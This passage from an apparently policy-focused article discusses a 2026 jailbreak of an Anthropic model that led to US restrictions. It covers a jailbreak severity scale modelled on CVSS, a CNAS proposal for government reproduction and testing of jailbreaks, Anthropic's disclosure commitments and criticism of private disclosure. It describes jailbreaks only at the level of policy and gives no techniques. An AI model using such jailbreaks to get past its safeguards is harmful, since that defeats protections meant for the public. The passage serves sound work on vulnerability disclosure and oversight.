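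The minimum makes it harder for a company to argue down a bad score for its own product, but it also stops assessors from lowering a score that the addition makes too high. Suppose all four axes ran from 0 to 4. A barely useful jailbreak that everyone knew about would get 1 for capability gain and 4 for discoverability, a total of 5. One that did an expert's work but remained secret would get 4 and 0, a total of 4. If their scores for breadth and ease of weaponization were equal, the barely useful jailbreak would score higher overall. Assessors could raise the dangerous one's level but not lower the other's.

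A jailbreak's level can fall over time. In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, it drops to zero when assessors repeat the calculation with today's tools as the baseline. An official who receives a CJS score therefore needs to know its date and which tools and models the assessors compared. Without those details, the official can't tell whether a low score means that the jailbreak was weak or that attackers already had something as good.

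The scale would not have ended the argument in June. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's jailbreak added nothing to existing tools, so it would have been rated CJS-0 whatever its scores on the other axes. By the officials' account, its capability gain would have been near the top of the range. Both sides would have seen that they disagreed about one measurement, the capability gain, but they would still have needed someone they both trusted to measure it.

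### A standing process in government

CNAS wants the government to take this role. Under its proposal, CAISI and the NSA would receive reports of new jailbreaks and reproduce each attack and variations on it. They would then test these attacks on other developers' models, judge their severity and pass the information to the rest of the government. They would also decide what to make public while keeping the security risk low. Each month they would meet developers to discuss whether attackers or defenders had the advantage.

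The response would depend on severity. For a minor jailbreak, the developer might only have to block the technique. As severity increased, it might change the safeguards more broadly, then check users' identities and, at the extreme, withdraw public access. The government could also help likely targets strengthen their systems.

In June, officials most needed someone to try the attack on other models. Anthropic eventually did, but it had more to lose from a bad result than anyone else. If CAISI had done it on the first day, officials might have learned before sending the letter that Haiku 4.5 could write the same exploit code. They might also have learned that the technique went further than Anthropic thought.

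The proposal doesn't say how quickly the agencies should reach a judgement, and a slow answer would be little use to officials who fear an attack that weekend. Developers might also doubt the NSA's impartiality if, as the Post reported, it was pushing for controls on Anthropic before anyone had jailbroken Fable 5. And CAISI could publish few results if officials have told it to keep its evaluations private.

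### What Anthropic promised the government

When the controls ended, Anthropic said it would give designated government agencies expanded early access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. Its technical staff would be available while the agencies tested them. Anthropic also said it would quickly investigate significant jailbreaks or patterns of misuse, notify the appropriate officials, and give the government the safeguards it builds in response for independent testing.

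The promise on retesting repairs may prove the most valuable, because officials could then check whether a repair also stops variations on the attack. The promise to notify is vaguer, because Anthropic defined neither "significant" nor "quickly". A promise to report anything rated CJS-2 or above on Anthropic's severity scale within 24 hours, for example, would be much easier to enforce. None of the promises commits Anthropic or the government to publishing the test results.

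Anthropic also said it would begin preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirmed the most severe kind of jailbreak, such as one that attackers were using to devastate power grids or banks. It said it was setting up a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. It also committed to showing agencies its threat reports before publication and providing staff and computing power for joint research.

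Lutnick's letter lifting the controls described the agreement more broadly. Reuters saw the letter, and *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists its conditions. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and address them, to cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report any malicious activity. Taken literally, "any" would include even crude phishing attempts that Anthropic's monitors catch. Lutnick added that his department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. That threat makes the commitments stronger than most voluntary ones, but neither he nor Anthropic has said publicly what would count as breaking them.

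### Whether private disclosure worked

There is a reasonable case for warning officials privately and for their acting before a full evaluation. The newsletter mtslive, in *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final*, gives officials some benefit of the doubt because they seem to have acted on time-sensitive information from a trusted third party. That third party, Amazon, had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had little reason to exaggerate. Only about a day passed between Jassy's call to Bessent and the order. If the jailbreak had unlocked all of Mythos's hacking skills, publishing it would have been reckless, and waiting for a full evaluation could have been too slow. The order was also reversible, unlike a serious attack on a bank, and officials restored access to the model within three weeks.

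This argument justifies secrecy on the first day much better than over the next 18. Once the model was offline, officials had time to say what evidence would satisfy them. By the end of June the new classifier blocked the technique, so publishing miss rates and a description of the tests would have given attackers little help. Secrecy is also harder to defend given Anthropic's position that weaker models can do everything in Amazon's report without a jailbreak. If that is right, releasing the report would give attackers almost nothing, unless it named unfixed flaws. If releasing it would help them, the finding was more serious than Anthropic suggests.

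The finding also reached the government largely by chance. Jassy was already on the phone to the White House, and he ended up reporting a software problem to the Treasury. Most researchers have no such route. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, he writes that, in FAR.AI's experience, companies usually listen but dispute how severe a finding is, decide alone when to update their safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act. A graduate student's report could therefore wait in a queue even if the same jailbreak, reported by a chief executive, could take a model offline worldwide.

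The shutdown could also discourage AI labs from being open with the government, as Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned, according to Nolan. A company that might lose its main product within hours of disclosing a weakness has a reason to describe it vaguely, or not to look for it. Whoever reports a weakness may suffer too. Amazon employees joked that their company had "snitched", according to Herrera and Nolan. Anthropic has since promised to disclose more, but it made that promise to a department that could switch its models off again.

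Some critics also object to the legal basis. Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter relied on powers never designed for publicly accessible AI systems and stood on "very shaky legal ground". Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided a statute sets out a transparent process based on technical facts.

### Developments since the shutdown

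While Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this wasn't "quite the process that we think is optimal". Again, officials could delay a model's release without publishing the test results that worried them.

Anthropic modeled its severity scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10, and people with years of CVSS experience criticized the scale. Resilient Cyber calls the scale's four axes a solid foundation but warns against repeating the mistakes made with CVSS. For years US agencies used CVSS scores to decide which flaws to fix first, although the scores don't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected system is exposed. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has now replaced that approach with one that considers such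 factors.

Jailbreak scores could mislead in the same way. The CJS scale rates a jailbreak technique regardless of where someone uses it, but the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent that can change a company's live systems than in a customer service chatbot. This is less of a problem for a government deciding whether to restrict a model everywhere than for a company deciding whether to keep using it.

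Resilient Cyber also doubts that people will trust a scale owned by the companies whose models it rates. The newsletter would prefer one owned by a body with broader membership, such as OWASP, a software security organisation that is developing its own scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The newsletter's author discloses that he is a founding member of that project.

In November the Frontier Model Forum proposed a CVSS-style rating for jailbreaks, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026). It grades them by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, much as Anthropic's draft does. Support from an industry body makes it more likely that several developers will use the same scale, but the companies being rated would still control it. There is no sign yet that a government has adopted either scale or set up the process CNAS proposed.

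The Forum's members already have a way to circulate the ratings. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes an agreement they signed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks. If they attached a severity score to each report, a developer could see which of its rivals' problems to check for first. Officials and the public would learn the score only if a member passed it on.
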